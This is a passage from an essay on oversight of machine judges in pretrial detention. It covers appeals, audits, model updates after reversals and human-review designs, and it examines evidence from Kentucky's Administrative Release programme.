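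Few people in jail could do this themselves. The system could automatically send every detention ruling to a public defender with the test results attached, but the defender's office would need enough staff to read them. Otherwise, people with private lawyers would find the faults that affected people like them, and other faults would remain.

Time is harder to provide, because an ordinary federal appeal takes about ten months. Reviewing a machine's ruling would require a different procedure that takes hours. Kentucky has a similar procedure for human rulings. Under the Kentucky Rules of Criminal Procedure's *Rule RCr 4.38*, a defendant who cannot meet the conditions of release and is still in jail 24 hours later, without an arraignment, can request a review in writing. The judge who set the conditions must then reconsider them and, if they stay the same, explain why in writing. Officials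 can miss such deadlines, however. Kentucky's staff have 24 hours to give a judge the information for a first decision, but under the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Ky. Admin. P. Ct. Justice. 2*, the defendant does not automatically go free if they are late. A rule that released people when the deadline passed would give the state a reason to meet it, but could occasionally free someone dangerous.

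Finally, the reviewing judge must not defer to the machine. Appeal judges defer to trial judges on facts and judgment partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses and has experience of such decisions. If they deferred to a machine in the same way, courts would end up approving its most common mistakes. The reviewer should decide the case afresh, ideally after reading the file and hearing Daniel but before seeing the machine's ruling, to limit automation bias.

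### Who changes the model after a reversal?

A human judge can learn from a reversal and take it into account next time, but someone has to alter a model. The court could add the new ruling to the instructions the model reads before each case, which is quick, but the model may apply the ruling too broadly or overlook it. The developer could instead retrain the model, but this may change its answers in cases unrelated to the appeal. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, said in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) that it is "unclear and undocumented" how current legal AI systems handle changing precedent.

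Before any update takes effect, the court could run the new version on several thousand old cases and publish how many rulings would change, and for whom. The judiciary would have to control this step, because otherwise an update might undo what someone had won on appeal.

The choice of which cases to appeal creates a less obvious bias. Prosecutors handle thousands of cases and can pick the ones most likely to move the model in their favour. Defendants usually want to be released, and lose interest in the appeal once they are. The federal government already appeals sentences rarely and selectively, and wins most of the time. If developers adjusted the model after each reversal, it could become steadily stricter even if every correction was right. To prevent this, the court would have to look for mistakes in detention rulings that nobody had appealed.

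Precedent would change as well. Appeal courts now learn about difficult questions partly because trial judges disagree and explain why. If every court used the same model, it would give one answer, and an appeal court might not realise that the question was open. A state could use two or three different models, but then a defendant's freedom would depend on which model was assigned to the case, as it now depends on which judge is.

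Judges also learn to review bail decisions by holding bail hearings themselves. Someone who has spent years on them knows what a rehearsed excuse sounds like and what a frightened 22-year-old tends to leave out. If machines took over those hearings, only the first generation of reviewers would have this experience. Later reviewers would have learned from files and the machine's rulings, which would make them worse at noticing what the machine missed.

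### Ways to keep a judge within reach

In the simplest design, anyone the machine detains can ask for a fresh hearing before a human judge. This might take no more of judges' time than the present system. Five-minute hearings for 100,000 people take about 8,300 hours, enough to give one in six of them a half-hour hearing instead. A half-hour hearing would suit Daniel, whose case depends on details that a shorter one would miss. But he has to ask for it, and someone who is ill, drunk or unable to read the form may not. Making the hearing automatic for everyone detained solves that problem, provided the machine doesn't detain so many people that hearings shrink back to five minutes. Fresh hearings also correct only individual cases, unless someone collects the results and looks for patterns.

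A second design lets the detainee choose between the machine and a judge. This respects people who feel strongly either way, including those who expect a judge to be prejudiced against them. But the choice is less free if the machine can rule tonight and no judge is available until Monday. Judges might also suspect that anyone who avoided the machine has a bad record. The public has an interest in the ruling too, but this design gives it no say in who makes it. The American Arbitration Association's scheme requires both sides to consent, but the same rule here would give prosecutors a veto and take away most of the detainee's choice.

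Random audits can catch mistakes that nobody appeals. Suppose human judges rehear 1% of the 100,000 cases without seeing the machine's ruling. In the invented example, about 60 of these 1,000 hearings would involve someone jailed because the machine treats every missed date as deliberate, which is enough to reveal a pattern. Only about one would involve the misread abbreviations, and that case would look like an ordinary disagreement between the judge and the machine. Judges also disagree a lot with one another, so a court would need several judges to hear some of the same cases before it blamed the machine. Audits would also help keep judges in practice. They would help a wrongly jailed person whose case is not in the sample only if they led to a later repair.

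The most cautious design lets a machine release people but never detain them, and sends anyone it does not release to a human judge. Because only a human can order detention, most of the moral objections to machine judges are much weaker. The risk falls on people whom a released defendant might harm, and on courts when defendants fail to appear.

### Automatic release in Kentucky

Kentucky has run a simple version of this last design for years. Between 2013 and 2017 it phased in Administrative Release, under which certain people leave jail on their own recognizance without a judge considering their case. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, describes three requirements. The case had to begin with an ordinary arrest, all the charges had to be on a list of minor non-violent, non-sexual offences, and the person's PSA score had to be below 8 on a combined scale from 2 to 12. About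 21% of cases qualified. Court staff apply a published checklist that includes the risk score, a system far simpler than a language model, but release still depends on a rule rather than a judge's decision.

Judges had rarely been so lenient. Before the programme, they released only 19.8% of the eligible group on their own recognizance, even though these were people with low scores and minor charges. Albright compared eligible and ineligible people in the same counties before and after the change, on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend:

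| Outcome for eligible people | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Release on own recognizance | up 50.5 percentage points |
| Release within a day of arrest | up 13.7 points, from 76% |
| Total hours in detention | down 42% |
| Missed court dates | up 3.3 points |
| New arrests before trial | up 0.7 points, not statistically significant |

The group as a whole spent 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed court date. Part of the reduction came from speed, since even people whom a judge would have released without payment no longer had to wait for the judge.

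The programme did some harm. Albright estimates that, among people who would otherwise have had to pay money bail, automatic release led to the rearrest of 4.6% of those who would have stayed out of trouble under money bail. For each such arrest, ten people avoided a longer stay in jail. This estimate is less certain than the others, and a county could reasonably accept or reject the trade-off.

These results suggest that standardized rules are not always worse for defendants than a judge's discretion. Kentucky judges had used their discretion strictly and unevenly. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Kentucky Has an Arbitrary Justice System Across Counties* reports that the share of defendants released without financial conditions ranged from 5% in McCracken County to 68% in Martin County. Tara Blair, who ran the state's pretrial services, says in Arnold Ventures' *Emptier Jails and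 Quicker Release* that wider release rules adopted during the pandemic made treatment more consistent. Arnold Ventures is not a neutral source, because it grew out of the foundation that developed the PSA.

Kentucky also shows how quickly a central rule can change. In August 2021 a single order from the state's Supreme Court ended administrative release for everyone at high risk of missing court, as Chief Justice Minton told the state's judges (*Supreme Court releases order amending emergency release schedule*, 2021). This time the change made the rule stricter. At least the order was public and came from a court, unlike the change to ICE's software.

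The programme continues as the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol, and the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* says it now includes some low-level felonies. Harder cases still go to a judge. Daniel scores 4 and 5, which would make 9 if the combined scale adds the two, so he would not have qualified under the rules Albright studied. For people who don't qualify, staff must call a judge within 24 hours of booking, according to Darcy (2026) in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*. The judge gets the citation, the criminal history and the risk scores. In the period Albright describes, staff usually reached the judge by phone, and the judge decided within a few minutes.
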